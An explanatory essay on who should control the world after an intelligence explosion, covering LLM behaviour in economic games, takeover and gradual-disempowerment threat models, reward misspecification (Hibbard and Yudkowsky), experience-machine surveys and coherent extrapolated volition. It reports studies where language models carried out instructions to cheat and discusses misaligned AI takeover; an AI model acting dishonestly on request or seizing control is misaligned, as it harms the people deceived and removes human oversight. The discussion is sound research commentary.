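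*Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (DeCelles et al., 2012) reports a more hopeful result from a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. Feeling powerful made people less selfish if being moral was central to their sense of who they were, and more selfish if it was not very important to them. Together, the two papers suggest that choosing the right person helps, but that past honesty may be a poor way of choosing. Both studied small sums or everyday decisions, so their findings may not hold for someone with absolute power.

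Researchers have had language models play similar games. In the dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has to accept the result. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* collected several such studies. In one, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was fairer than human participants in the dictator game and cooperated in about 65% of prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. Other models did worse. In repeated games of the dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner who had betrayed it once. Meta's Llama 3 exploited any opponent who didn't always cooperate.

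In another of the studies, agents played a game in which they could see how their peers had recently behaved before deciding whether to give them something. Over successive generations, groups of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became reliably cooperative, while groups of GPT-4o ended up giving nothing. So "AI" is too broad a category for the comparison, just as "humans" is. All of these models are old by the standards of 2026, and none of them stood to gain or lose any money, which makes it easier to be generous.

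In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025), participants instructed either another person or a language model to do a task in which they could earn more by cheating. The models were far more likely than the people to carry out instructions to cheat outright. Explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. An AI that is honest when left to itself may therefore still be dishonest on request. This makes human takeovers in particular more worrying, because would-be dictators have always needed accomplices, who sometimes refuse, and AIs may refuse less often.

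### When would an AI be a good successor?

An AI is usually called unaligned if it isn't trying to do what people want. In *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018), Paul Christiano asked whether a future run by such an AI could still be good. He separated the question of whether an AI can suffer, and so ought to be treated well, from the question of whether it would be good if the AI got what it wanted. People often confuse the two, but an AI that deserves kindness could still rule very badly.

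Many people feel that we should be glad for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano suspected that these people were thinking of AIs as children. He argued that it would be just as accurate to think of AIs as corporations. The future might then belong to an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of profit. Such a future might have moral value, but nobody should assume that it would.

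He then described an AI, admittedly an implausible one, that might deserve to succeed us. Suppose we simulated evolution on a computer until it produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than our own. We would watch how its members behaved and give them control of our world only if they were "nice", meaning roughly that they would hand control to another civilisation in their position instead of risking extinction. The idea is a form of the Golden Rule. If civilisations in danger were willing to hand over control to others that shared this policy, each would have a better chance of leaving something worthwhile behind.

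*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary written partly with GPT models, raises two practical problems with the test. The simulated people might pretend to be nice, and they might suffer, since pain guides behaviour in so many animals. The test would also be hard to apply to the AIs companies are building, which are trained on text and feedback and have no history as a civilisation. But it shifts attention from whether a successor resembles us to how it would treat someone weaker than itself.

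Christiano preferred an aligned AI even if a good successor was available, because people who keep control can hand it over later but may not be able to take it back once they have. He saw the good successor as a backup in case alignment proved too difficult.

### Good for us, or good for everyone?

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, thinks people expect too much of alignment. An aligned AI does what its users want, and they mostly want things for themselves, their families and their friends. In US government figures for 2019, gifts and charity made up only 3.1% of the median household's spending. If AIs made everyone immensely rich, Barnett expects people would still spend mostly on themselves, as they have while growing richer in the past. They might still cause great suffering to other beings when avoiding it was expensive, as most meat eaters do now.

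So an AI could be aligned without bringing about anything morally impressive. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (Barnett, 2024) asks what follows under three moral views. A total utilitarian wants as much wellbeing as possible, whoever has it. A "species preservationist" wants humanity to continue. On the third view, what matters is the lives of people who exist now or will exist soon.

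| Moral view | Is alignment valuable? | Is a long delay to AI valuable? |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | Unclear, perhaps neutral | Unclear, perhaps neutral |
| Species preservationist | Clearly yes | Yes, if AI poses more than a negligible risk to the species |
| People living now | Clearly yes | Probably not, if the risk of extinction is below one in three |

*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* calls the preference for human values over AI values largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. Barnett argues that unaligned AIs might be conscious and enjoy getting what they want, even if what they want seems arbitrary to us. A luxury watch, he notes, isn't obviously a worthier goal than a paperclip. He thinks consciousness is unlikely to be rare, since it seems to have developed separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than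 530 million years ago. He also argues that even unaligned AIs would probably share many human moral concepts because they learn from human writing.

One objection is that happiness created on purpose may far outweigh happiness that arises by accident. Suppose people spend 3% of their resources on deliberately creating good lives, and each unit of this spending produces 100 times as much wellbeing as a unit of ordinary consumption. That 3% would then produce about three times as much wellbeing as the other 97%. A total utilitarian should therefore care less about how selfish people are on average than about whether some of them try to do good on a large scale, and we know that some do. Barnett replies that unaligned AIs might do so too, and that many ordinary human preferences, such as keeping nature wild, get in the way of maximising wellbeing. His reply suggests that an AI future could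 be good, but gives little reason to expect that it would be.

Another objection repeats Christiano's point about keeping options open. Barnett answered that this assumes the people who keep control will choose well. They will also die and leave the choice to another generation, so waiting also changes who is in charge. Keeping an option is worth less if nobody is likely to use it, but losing it would matter a great deal if the AI's goals turned out to be worthless.

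Some people who favour human control still don't think it guarantees a good future. In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover by a misaligned AI at 35%, and the chance of any catastrophe, including power grabs by people, at about 50%. He also guessed that if humans stayed in control and most countries were about as democratic as France, the future would achieve only 10% or 20% of its potential value. He thought much of the rest would be lost because people wouldn't think hard about what to do with the future.

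Putting living people first leads to different advice. On this view, your survival matters a great deal, and whether a distant galaxy contains happy machines doesn't matter. But this view can also favour taking risks, because people who wait for safer AI may die of old age. Barnett cites a model by the economist Chad Jones in which the answer depends on how quickly extra wealth stops improving a life. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, a one-in-three risk of extinction can be worth taking for the wealth AI might bring. If the benefit of wealth levels off towards a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. But a large fall in deaths could justify a large risk under either assumption, because years of life gained and lost are measured in the same units.

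That result covers only the people alive at the time and leaves out who decides to take the risk. Someone aged 80 with a bad heart has much more reason to accept those odds than a child, who can't refuse them.

### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control without the seizure of power that everything above assumes. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Once AIs can do these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions need people less, and people lose influence over them.

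Each step towards relying on AI could be sensible, since a company that insists on human managers may lose its business to one that doesn't, and a minister who ignores good AI advice will make worse decisions. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder for people to keep it in another. If a government gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, it has less reason to listen to voters who want to regulate them. People might still hold elections and sign documents long after they had stopped deciding much.

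This weakens both sides of the argument about takeovers. There is no usurper whose character we can infer, so we can't predict the outcome from the dark triad or a failure of corrigibility. Every AI might be polite and do exactly what its owner asked. Starting with humans in charge doesn't help much either. Greenblatt's estimate for democratic human control explicitly excludes the possibility that this control slowly decays.

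People could lose influence without becoming poor. A comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* distinguishes a world where people get less than 1% of all income but live well from one where AIs keep them in poverty. The first is quite possible arithmetically, since 1% of a world economy a thousand times larger than today's would give people ten times their current income. But they would depend on others to keep paying them, and would have little to bargain with if the payments stopped.

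Some writers would rather hand over power deliberately. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values can change as they reflect, provided the AIs are first aligned, coherent and well tested. A LessWrong reader who discussed Davidson's argument suggested a more cautious arrangement, in which an AI would serve as a branch of government for a fixed term, after which people could choose a different AI or abolish the post. Unlike gradual disempowerment, a fixed term sets a date for people to reconsider, but it works only if they can still remove an AI that resists.

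## What would make life after an intelligence explosion good for the person living it?

Whether humans or AIs end up in charge, the simplest account of a good life is that it should be pleasant. A superintelligence trying to make life pleasant would need some way to tell how people feel, and an early proposal was to have it read their facial expressions.

### Teaching a machine to recognise happiness

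Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, wanted machines to love all humans unconditionally. He didn't trust fixed rules of conduct, because a superintelligent machine might look for loopholes in them. Instead, engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into more intelligent machines as a source of reward, so that those machines would learn to do more of whatever made people happy. Machines could also learn to predict people's future happiness, and to value their health and wealth.

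Hibbard warned against reducing all this to average happiness. If nine people have a happiness of 8 out of 10 and one has a happiness of 1, the average is 7.3, and it rises to 8 if the unhappy person dies. He wanted the machine to be like a mother who values every child and gives the most attention to the one who needs it most.

Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories*, on the site Read the Sequences, explains why he thought the proposal could end with a galaxy covered in microscopic smiley faces. Suppose engineers show an AI photos of smiles, frowns, cats and boats, and it learns to pick out the smiles every time. A vast number of rules would sort those photos correctly. One rule accepts only smiling people, while another also accepts a smiling face made of a few molecules. None of the photos contains a molecular face, so the AI can't tell from them which rule the engineers have in mind.

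He illustrates the problem with a story he admits may be a legend. US Army researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it did perfectly on their photos but no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

If an AI's goal were to make people smile, the error in that goal might not show until it was too late. A weak AI can get people to smile only by pleasing them, so the goal would seem to work well, but a superintelligence could manufacture smiles without pleasing anyone.

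*Reply to AIRisk* (2006), by Hibbard, called the objection contradictory because it describes an AI that is clever enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a smiley face from a human one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) repeats the point that counting smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence. But Yudkowsky wasn't claiming that the AI would be confused. His email *Two draft papers* (2006) pointed out that an AI doesn't inspect its own code and hand it back if the code does the wrong thing. The rule it has learned is what it wants, so it could know exactly what the engineers had meant and have no reason to care.

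This answers the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't show that a well-trained AI would learn the bad rule. Hibbard was right to expect machines to become very good at recognising faces. But Yudkowsky's other example doesn't depend on a recognition error. Even an AI with a perfect idea of a human smile could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

### Hibbard's repairs

By the time of this exchange, Hibbard had already changed the design. His 2004 paper *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* proposed two learning processes. One would learn to recognise happiness, and people would keep correcting it by agreeing or disagreeing with its judgements. The other would learn how to act, with recognised happiness as its reward. Long-term happiness would count for much more than immediate pleasure, and unhappiness would count for more than happiness. The dead would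 stay in the calculation at the lowest possible score, so that killing an unhappy person could never improve the total.

That last change fixes the problem with averages but not the problem of altered faces or brains. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two versions. He argued that an AI that needs people to agree that they are happy can produce this agreement by making huge numbers of things that resemble a programmer saying yes.

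Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, conceded that his original proposal might lead an AI to alter humans so that they expressed more happiness. His new design changes who does the judging. The AI first builds a detailed model of each person as they are today. It then shows each model a possible future and asks for a rating, from 0 to 1, of that person's own life there. For *n* people, the value of the future is

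U = [f(r₁) + f(r₂) + … + f(rₙ)] / n

where r₁ is the rating from the first person's model, and so on. The function f rises more steeply at low ratings than at high ones, so the AI gains more by helping someone at 0.2 than by helping someone at 0.8.

With invented ratings, the effect of asking today's person looks like this:

| Possible future | Rating by the person living in it | Rating by the same person today |
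|---|---|---|
| Good health, more free time | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Brain surgery that causes permanent bliss | 1.0 | 0.1 |

An AI guided by the first column operates on everyone. Using the second column instead removes the reason to operate, because surgery can't change what people thought before it.

This is an improvement, but it has drawbacks. The models are shown only a short stretch of each future, and a pleasant afternoon may be a poor guide to the decades before it. Hibbard admits that the design is extremely intrusive, since the AI must know everyone well enough to predict their opinion of any conceivable life. He also thinks that running the world forever on today's values would be a catastrophe, so the AI must keep relearning what people value. But the people who supply the later ratings will have grown up with the AI, and it will have influenced them even if it had no motive to make them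 easier to please.

The design also doesn't assume that happiness is what people want. Hibbard hoped that humanity would use superintelligence for scientific discovery and regarded a future of pure pleasure as a dead end.

### The experience machine

Suppose an AI avoided every trick above and gave people real, lasting pleasure. The best-known argument that this still wouldn't be enough comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *The Experience Machine* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. He asked whether you should plug in for life.

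A later version of the story removes some reasons to refuse. Friendly beings from another galaxy look after the machines, everyone else can have one too, and you forget plugging in. If only pleasure and pain matter to how well your life goes, you should plug in. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that something besides experience matters to them.

For decades, many philosophers thought the experience machine decisively refuted hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that the argument is an inference to the best explanation. Reality matters to most people, and the best explanation is supposed to be that reality is good for us. So the argument weakens if something else better explains why people refuse to plug in.

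One possible explanation for people's refusal to enter the experience machine is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine that they were already in the machine and could choose to leave. He gave each version of the question to 24 students. 87% chose to stay when told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and half did when told that they were really millionaires in Monaco.

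*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students refused the machine in Nozick's story. Weijers then wrote a version intended to remove the bias. In it, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, has had most of his best experiences in the machine, and must now choose one or the other for good. This time a small majority thought the machine would be better for him.

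But Boris's machine offers much more pleasure than his real life does. Someone could think that reality matters and still advise him to take the machine, just as someone who values free time could still accept a very well-paid job with long hours. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore made the two lives equally happy and put the question to 81 people online, 73 of whom chose reality.

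In later tests reported in *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked 140 American adults about a more enjoyable machine for themselves. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines.

| Test | The choice | Preferred the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 79 students | Nozick's machine or your present life | 16% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Stay in the machine or wake up in prison | 87% |
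| De Brigard, 24 students | Stay in the machine or wake up a millionaire | 50% |
| Weijers, about 80 students | More pleasure for Boris in the machine | 55% |
| Rowland, 81 adults | Equal pleasure for Boris in both | 10% |
| Weijers, 140 adults | A more enjoyable machine for yourself | 42% |
| Weijers, 101 adults | The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 68% |

### How much does status quo bias explain?

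Status quo bias explains part of the refusals, but probably not most of them. Weijers attributed 12 points of the roughly 40-percentage-point difference between Nozick's story and the story of Boris to making neither life the status quo. Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself accounted for another 12, some of which may also be status quo bias, since people feel less attached to a stranger's present life. Removing other distractions accounted for the remaining 16.

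These distractions were common. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that about a third of those who refused in Weijers's first test had rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Philosophers did no better in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr. Some of them said they couldn't abandon a husband or a son, which is a good reason to stay out but has no bearing on whether the machine would be pleasant enough for the person inside.

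De Brigard's results also have another explanation. Students who left the machine would have lost everyone they knew, so they may have chosen to stay out of loyalty rather than inertia. The philosopher Basil Smith raised this objection, and Weijers's last two tests support it. Acceptance rose from 42% to 68% when the scenario put participants' families and friends in machines too, even though participants would meet only copies of them. Many participants, then, valued reality in large part for the people in it.

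Even after all the corrections, about 45% of Weijers's students wanted Boris to give up a far more enjoyable life for a real one, and status quo bias can't easily explain their answers. Rowland's result looks even stronger, but the survey didn't offer the answer that both lives are equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this omission a serious mistake. Rowland notes that only one of the 73 people who chose reality said in their explanation that it made no difference. However, Boris gave up no pleasure by choosing reality, so anyone who thought there was a small chance that reality matters had a reason to choose it. The result therefore doesn't show how much pleasure people would give up for a real life.

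Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, argues that even surveys in which most people favour a machine don't show that most people are open to hedonism. That seems right, since the machines in these surveys offer adventure and apparent achievement as well as pleasure. But refusing a machine isn't a fixed part of human nature. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, notes that some people already find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. In Weijers's 2018 data, people who were interested in virtual reality or had recently felt depressed were more likely to accept a machine. He tested many possible factors, so these links need confirmation, but it makes sense that a machine appeals more to people whose real lives are going badly.

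These experiments give a planner reason to treat pleasure as a large part of a good life and to avoid putting people in machines without asking them. They don't settle what people would do if reality itself were very pleasant.

### Challenge and purpose when machines do everything better

An intelligence explosion might make reality feel a little like the experience machine, because you could write a novel but an AI could write a better one in a second. Yudkowsky took up this problem in his Fun Theory essays of 2008 and 2009, where he asked what a future worth living in would contain once poverty and disease were gone.

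Yudkowsky observes that people don't want all their difficulties removed. Players of a computer game want to get through it themselves, and a button that took them straight to the end would spoil it. The challenges should also be new. He discusses a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who alters his mind so that he can spend lifetimes contentedly carving table legs. Yudkowsky thinks, by contrast, that a good life has to keep teaching the person something. It should also keep getting gradually better, because people get used to any fixed level of comfort.

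He also worries about autonomy, because a superintelligence that arranged every detail of people's lives for the best would leave them with no decisions that mattered. He would prefer it to improve background conditions, as a better climate would, and let people run their own lives. He doubts that humans should share the world with minds that outclass them at everything, because humans would then have only a minor role in their own history.

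Relationships are the hardest part to protect, because machines could be better company than people. In Yudkowsky's short story *Failed Utopia #4-2*, an AI moves men and women to different planets and gives each of them an artificial companion designed to suit them perfectly. They will probably be happier, but the hero is horrified because he has lost his wife, and affection from someone else doesn't replace her. The philosopher Shelly Kagan makes a similar point with the example of a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they were all pretending. Most people think he had a worse life than a man whose family really loved him.

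Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) examines the loss of purpose in more detail. Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence, assumes that those dangers have passed. He distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, and people fill their days with sport, study, shopping and raising children. In deep redundancy, these activities lose their point as well, because a drug keeps you fit without exercise, a machine puts knowledge straight into your brain, an AI can predict better than you can which sofa you'll like, and a robot may be a better parent.

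Bostrom offers five things that could still make life good. The first is pleasure, which could go far beyond anything people feel now. The second is experience with rich content, such as appreciating beauty or truth. People could also do things for their own sake, as friends do when they go for a walk with no destination. They could take on artificial purposes, as golfers do. Golfers aim to get the ball in the hole themselves, so a machine couldn't achieve that for them. Finally, some purposes come from other people and from traditions. If your grandmother wanted you to light a candle for her every year, a robot couldn't fulfil that wish for you.

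Golf shows that an activity can be absorbing even if nobody needs the result. But golfers can decide at any moment that the game is silly, and a life made entirely of such games might feel arbitrary. The candle is less arbitrary because it depends on someone else's wish, which you can't cancel. This example suggests that purpose after an intelligence explosion would depend heavily on people still caring what other people do. Yudkowsky would hold the machines back to leave room for human effort, while Bostrom looks for kinds of effort that would still have a purpose without that limit. However, an AI that left people to find a cure for themselves would be letting patients die in the meantime.

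### Perhaps leisure is enough

A sceptic can reply that this is a problem for ambitious intellectuals. Most people never write a great novel or cure a disease, and many like their lives. Hibbard observes that most people work only because they need the money. It seems odd to tell someone who enjoys football, gossip and long lunches that they lack purpose.

The sceptic can also point out that boredom is only a feeling. A superintelligence that can cure diseases could presumably cure boredom too, and then the man with the table legs would have nothing to complain about. He wouldn't want to become Yudkowsky any more than Yudkowsky would want to become him.

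I think the sceptic is right about useful work. Children and contented pensioners show that a life can go well without it. The argument about boredom is weaker, because it applies equally to Hibbard's brain surgery. If any change is acceptable provided the person enjoys the result, then so is the permanent smile. A person today can reasonably want protection from that without claiming that everyone should climb mountains. So the sceptic's case supports letting people choose an easy life much more strongly than it supports giving them one by altering their minds.

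### What people say they want

If maximising pleasure were the right goal, people with no practical limits would presumably ask for as much of it as possible. The psychologist Matthew Hornsey and colleagues tested this in *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?* (2018) by asking people on several continents, 2,392 in one study and 6,239 in another, to choose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem, intelligence and length of life.

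The answers were modest. People typically wanted about three-quarters of the maximum of a good thing, though many more asked for perfect health than for perfect happiness. The median ideal IQ was about 130, which is high but not exceptional. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years, and it rose only to 120 when participants imagined a pill that would keep them young.

People in cultures that the psychologists call holistic, including China, Japan and India, chose lower levels for their ideal selves than people elsewhere did. People in these cultures tend to expect good and bad to come together and each to turn into the other. A habit of avoiding the ends of a rating scale doesn't seem to explain the difference, because it also appeared for IQ and lifespan, which people gave as ordinary numbers. Such a habit should also have affected answers about the ideal society, but the difference disappeared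 on that question.

A University of Texas survey of more than 900 American adults, reported in Slashdot's *New Study*, also found modest wishes about lifespan. Only 33% said they would take a pill that made them immortal. Most people in all three age groups turned it down, including a group whose average age was 88. People may have answered this way because they pictured endless old age or watching their friends die. Someone who wants at 40 to live to 90 may also feel differently at 89. An AI that treated the earlier answer as final would make an error that nobody could undo, whereas a person who has lived longer than they wished can still decide to stop living.

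People also differ in the kind of world they want. Julian Fernando and colleagues, in *Greens or Space Invaders* (2020), identified two popular utopias, a green one in which people live in close communities and in harmony with nature, and a science-fiction one in which advanced technology provides for everyone. The green utopia motivated people more to work for social change, although an intelligence explosion seems to lead more naturally to the science-fiction one.

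In blog posts from 2021, Holden Karnofsky argued that descriptions of utopia often put readers off because they tend to sound dull, uniform and alien. A story needs conflict, and any detailed picture of daily life leaves out the people who would hate that life. He also surveyed people online about short descriptions of different utopias. One that emphasised freedom, in which people had plenty of money and chose their own activities, was among the better received. This may be partly because each reader can imagine the details they prefer, and readers might disagree as much as ever if they had to settle those details together.

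In the largest recent study of hopes for AI, Anthropic used its own AI to interview about 81,000 users of its Claude models in 159 countries. It published the results in 2026 as *What 81,000 People Want from AI*. The most common hope, held by about 19%, was to do better work. Others wanted more free time, more money, help organising their lives or help becoming a better person. The respondents had already chosen to use AI, and they were mostly describing the next few years. Still, a superintelligence might make it pointless to be good at one's job, which was what they most often hoped for.

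Hardly anyone wants to be ill, lonely or unfree, and the differences in these studies are often about how much pleasure, intelligence or time is enough. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, Ann's ideal level of pleasure is 60, Ben's is 75 and Cho's is 100. An AI that maximises pleasure gives everyone 100 and satisfies only Cho. One that aims for the average ideal gives everyone about 78 and satisfies nobody exactly. One that lets each person choose their own level satisfies all three.

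A single definition could therefore guarantee everyone basics such as health and freedom from severe pain, and leave anything beyond them to individual choice. This works less well for goods that people have to share. Ann can't choose to live in a village without advanced technology if Ben's flying cars pass over it all day. This approach also relies on people's present wishes, though nobody has tried living to 300 or being twice as clever.

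## What would people agree on if they knew more and thought longer?

People often want different futures because they believe different things about the world. The Dexters and Sinisters, rival parties on a fictional planet, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, so a good study of crashes could settle their dispute. Yudkowsky adds that the planet's inhabitants would instead call driving a moral issue and pick sides partly out of loyalty to their party. Outsiders can see that party loyalty has nothing to do with road safety, and a visitor to Earth might say the same about some of our disputes.

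Suppose the study shows that driving on the right is safer. Sinisters who care only about accidents will come to favor it. Others may discover that they also care about keeping their grandparents' customs, or about never giving in to a Dexter, and crash statistics can't change that. A superintelligence would still have to deal with the part of the dispute that the facts don't settle.

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which an AI would act on the wishes that people would share if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were.

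### Extrapolating one person

A friend asks you to fetch some orange juice from the fridge. There isn't any, so you bring lemonade, because you expect that your friend would have asked for it if they had seen inside the fridge. You have used your idea of your friend's mind to predict what they would want if they knew one more fact. The example comes from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online encyclopedia entry from 2016. In another version, the fridge contains orange juice, but it is poisonous, and a helper who does exactly what your friend asked will kill them.

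Besides facts, the AI would add arguments and self-knowledge. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what feuds do to a civilisation. Someone else might campaign to outlaw green shoes and sincerely believe they are doing it for the public good. If they could see all their emotions written down, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and might drop the campaign.

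Yudkowsky also wants the AI to take account of people's wish to be better than they are. In his example, Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred but says that Steve is a danger to others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become a person who doesn't hate, so the AI should leave the murder out of Fred's extrapolated wishes. This goes further than the lemonade example, because your friend would thank you at once and Fred would not. Yudkowsky holds an AI to different rules than humans. Between humans, he thinks that Fred's "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should settle the matter, since we predict each other badly and enjoy interfering too much.

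He uses three rough measures of how far the AI can trust an extrapolation. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. *Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is, as when you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would not want a banana if you got one but would complain if you didn't.

### From one person to everyone

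Once the AI has extrapolated everyone's wishes, it looks for agreement. Almost everyone would want to stop a rogue AI from turning them into paperclips, but they wouldn't agree on the best pizza topping. So the AI should prevent the paperclips and let people choose their own toppings. Critics often object that people's wishes won't be coherent. LessWrong's entry on CEV quotes Yudkowsky's reply that "coherent" is an instruction to the AI to act only where it finds agreement and to keep the other options open, not a prediction that people will agree.

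Even one person's preferences can be inconsistent. Some people would choose onions over pineapple on a pizza, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. Arbital's entry lists several ways an AI could still help such a person. It could offer all three toppings at once and see which one they take, or serve the one they would enjoy most. It could work out what they would ask for if someone explained to them that their preferences were circular. It could also let them choose the topping and focus its own effort on making sure the pizza isn't poisoned.

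The original proposal considered how strong and clear people's wishes were, as well as how many people held them. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves have an 80% chance of placing enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. This caution makes sense, but sometimes the same act prevents one thing and brings about another. Abolishing slavery, for example, stops a practice and also imposes a new social order on people who don't want it.

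The scheme is attractive because people who disagree about the answer might agree on the method. Suppose two scientists' figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program their own figure into an AI, and both would reject a figure halfway between, but both could accept an AI that works out the mass from the evidence. Similarly, a devout Muslim and an atheist might agree to the scheme more easily before anyone knows the result, because each might expect that people who knew more and thought longer would come round to their view.

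People would still have to agree on whose wishes to extrapolate. CEV gives equal weight to every living human. A commenter on Arbital's entry objected that a rich person could argue for weighting people by their present influence, a traditionalist for including the dead, and a parent of many children for including future generations. Equal weights would also take a great deal of power away from the researchers, investors and regulators who could block the project. The entry defends "everyone alive" as the simplest line that people involved in today's politics could settle on, and adds that the living can still include the dead or animals if they would want that on reflection. This defense is about keeping the peace, but the rich person can defend weighting by influence in the same way, since the people with the most power to start a fight lose the most from equal weights.

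### What Yudkowsky took back

Yudkowsky dropped his rules about coherence from the starting procedure two days after writing them, but left both the rules and the retraction in the paper. He had confused a description of a pleasant world with a procedure for getting started. He meant CEV only as the start, after which humanity's extrapolated wishes would determine what came next, which might be a constitution, a different kind of AI or nothing at all. If the starting procedure required broad compromise on every change, people would find it almost impossible to agree to drop that requirement. So he recast the balancing of 10% against 60%, and the extra weight for "no", as features that humanity might add later.

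Without those rules, a large majority could do more or less what it liked. Yudkowsky accepted that if 80% of people were selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the kinder 20%, or to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. A questioner wanted to rule this out with inalienable rights. Yudkowsky refused because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and he expected humanity's extrapolated wishes to produce a better list.

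Arbital's later version has a partial remedy in case the project's contributors, once extrapolated themselves, would find the first result too horrible to allow. The AI would then repeat the extrapolation, leaving out any part of a person that would ignore everyone else's wishes if it had unchecked power. Someone who thinks it is fine to disregard others has little basis for objecting to this exclusion.

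The entry also advises against using CEV for the first powerful AI, because even "know more" is hard to define for a machine and the AI would be running the world with nobody to correct it. The first powerful AI should instead do one limited job that removes the immediate danger. People might agree in advance to build CEV second.

### Would people's wishes converge?

The case for expecting agreement is that many disputes rest on errors of fact, poor reasoning or impulses that people would disown. Yudkowsky also expects the mutual hatreds of Catholics and Protestants in Belfast to cancel out, while love for everyone adds up. In his 2001 plan, selfish wishes cancelled out in the same way.

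In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith called convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He extended a standard argument about AI to people. The argument is that an AI with slightly wrong values would produce a nearly worthless future, because two sets of values can agree about every familiar choice and still disagree completely about the best possible outcome, and the search for that outcome goes far beyond familiar cases.

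This reasoning applies to humans as well as AIs. Classical utilitarians want to increase happiness and reduce suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would pay for a hospital. But if they controlled the galaxies, classical utilitarians would fill them with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer them empty. Carlsmith cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to railway lines around San Francisco. The lines share a track for several stations, so it doesn't matter at first which train you board, but they then run to opposite ends of the map.

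Further thought may not lead people to agree. If you have a false belief about how much weight a bridge can carry, evidence will eventually show that you're wrong, but no similar evidence will correct someone whose values are consistent but different from yours. Much of what people want is also for themselves and their families, and thinking for longer may not change that.

Philosophers met a related problem in theories that define what is good for you as what a fully informed version of you would want for you. David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could keep every possible life in mind as it would be experienced and compare them all, because some lives feel as they do only to people who have never known the alternatives. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that learning so much would change a person, and that the order in which they learned it could affect who they became. So extrapolating even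 one person's wishes might give several answers. Yudkowsky conceded that CEV as a whole might also reach different stable results from different starting definitions, and he was willing to accept any of them that made a good place to live.

Sobel also worried that a perfected adviser might look at your ordinary life with horror and recommend death. A commenter on Arbital's entry suggested limiting the adviser to knowledge and skills that you could acquire yourself with enough time and resources. Such an adviser would regard you as misinformed rather than hopeless. This deals with the horror, but the order in which the adviser learned things would still matter.

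In *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one reader replied that one person's values can depend on another's. If part of what Ann wants is for Ben to get what he wants, she would leave room for him even if she had unlimited power and his tastes were odd. Another reader imagined people who each care only about their own dinner. Their values don't overlap, but they would all happily build an AI that feeds everybody. A third suspected that people's grand theories are mostly rationalisations, and that people who disagree about whether to endanger one person to save ten might act much more alike if they were in charge of such decisions.

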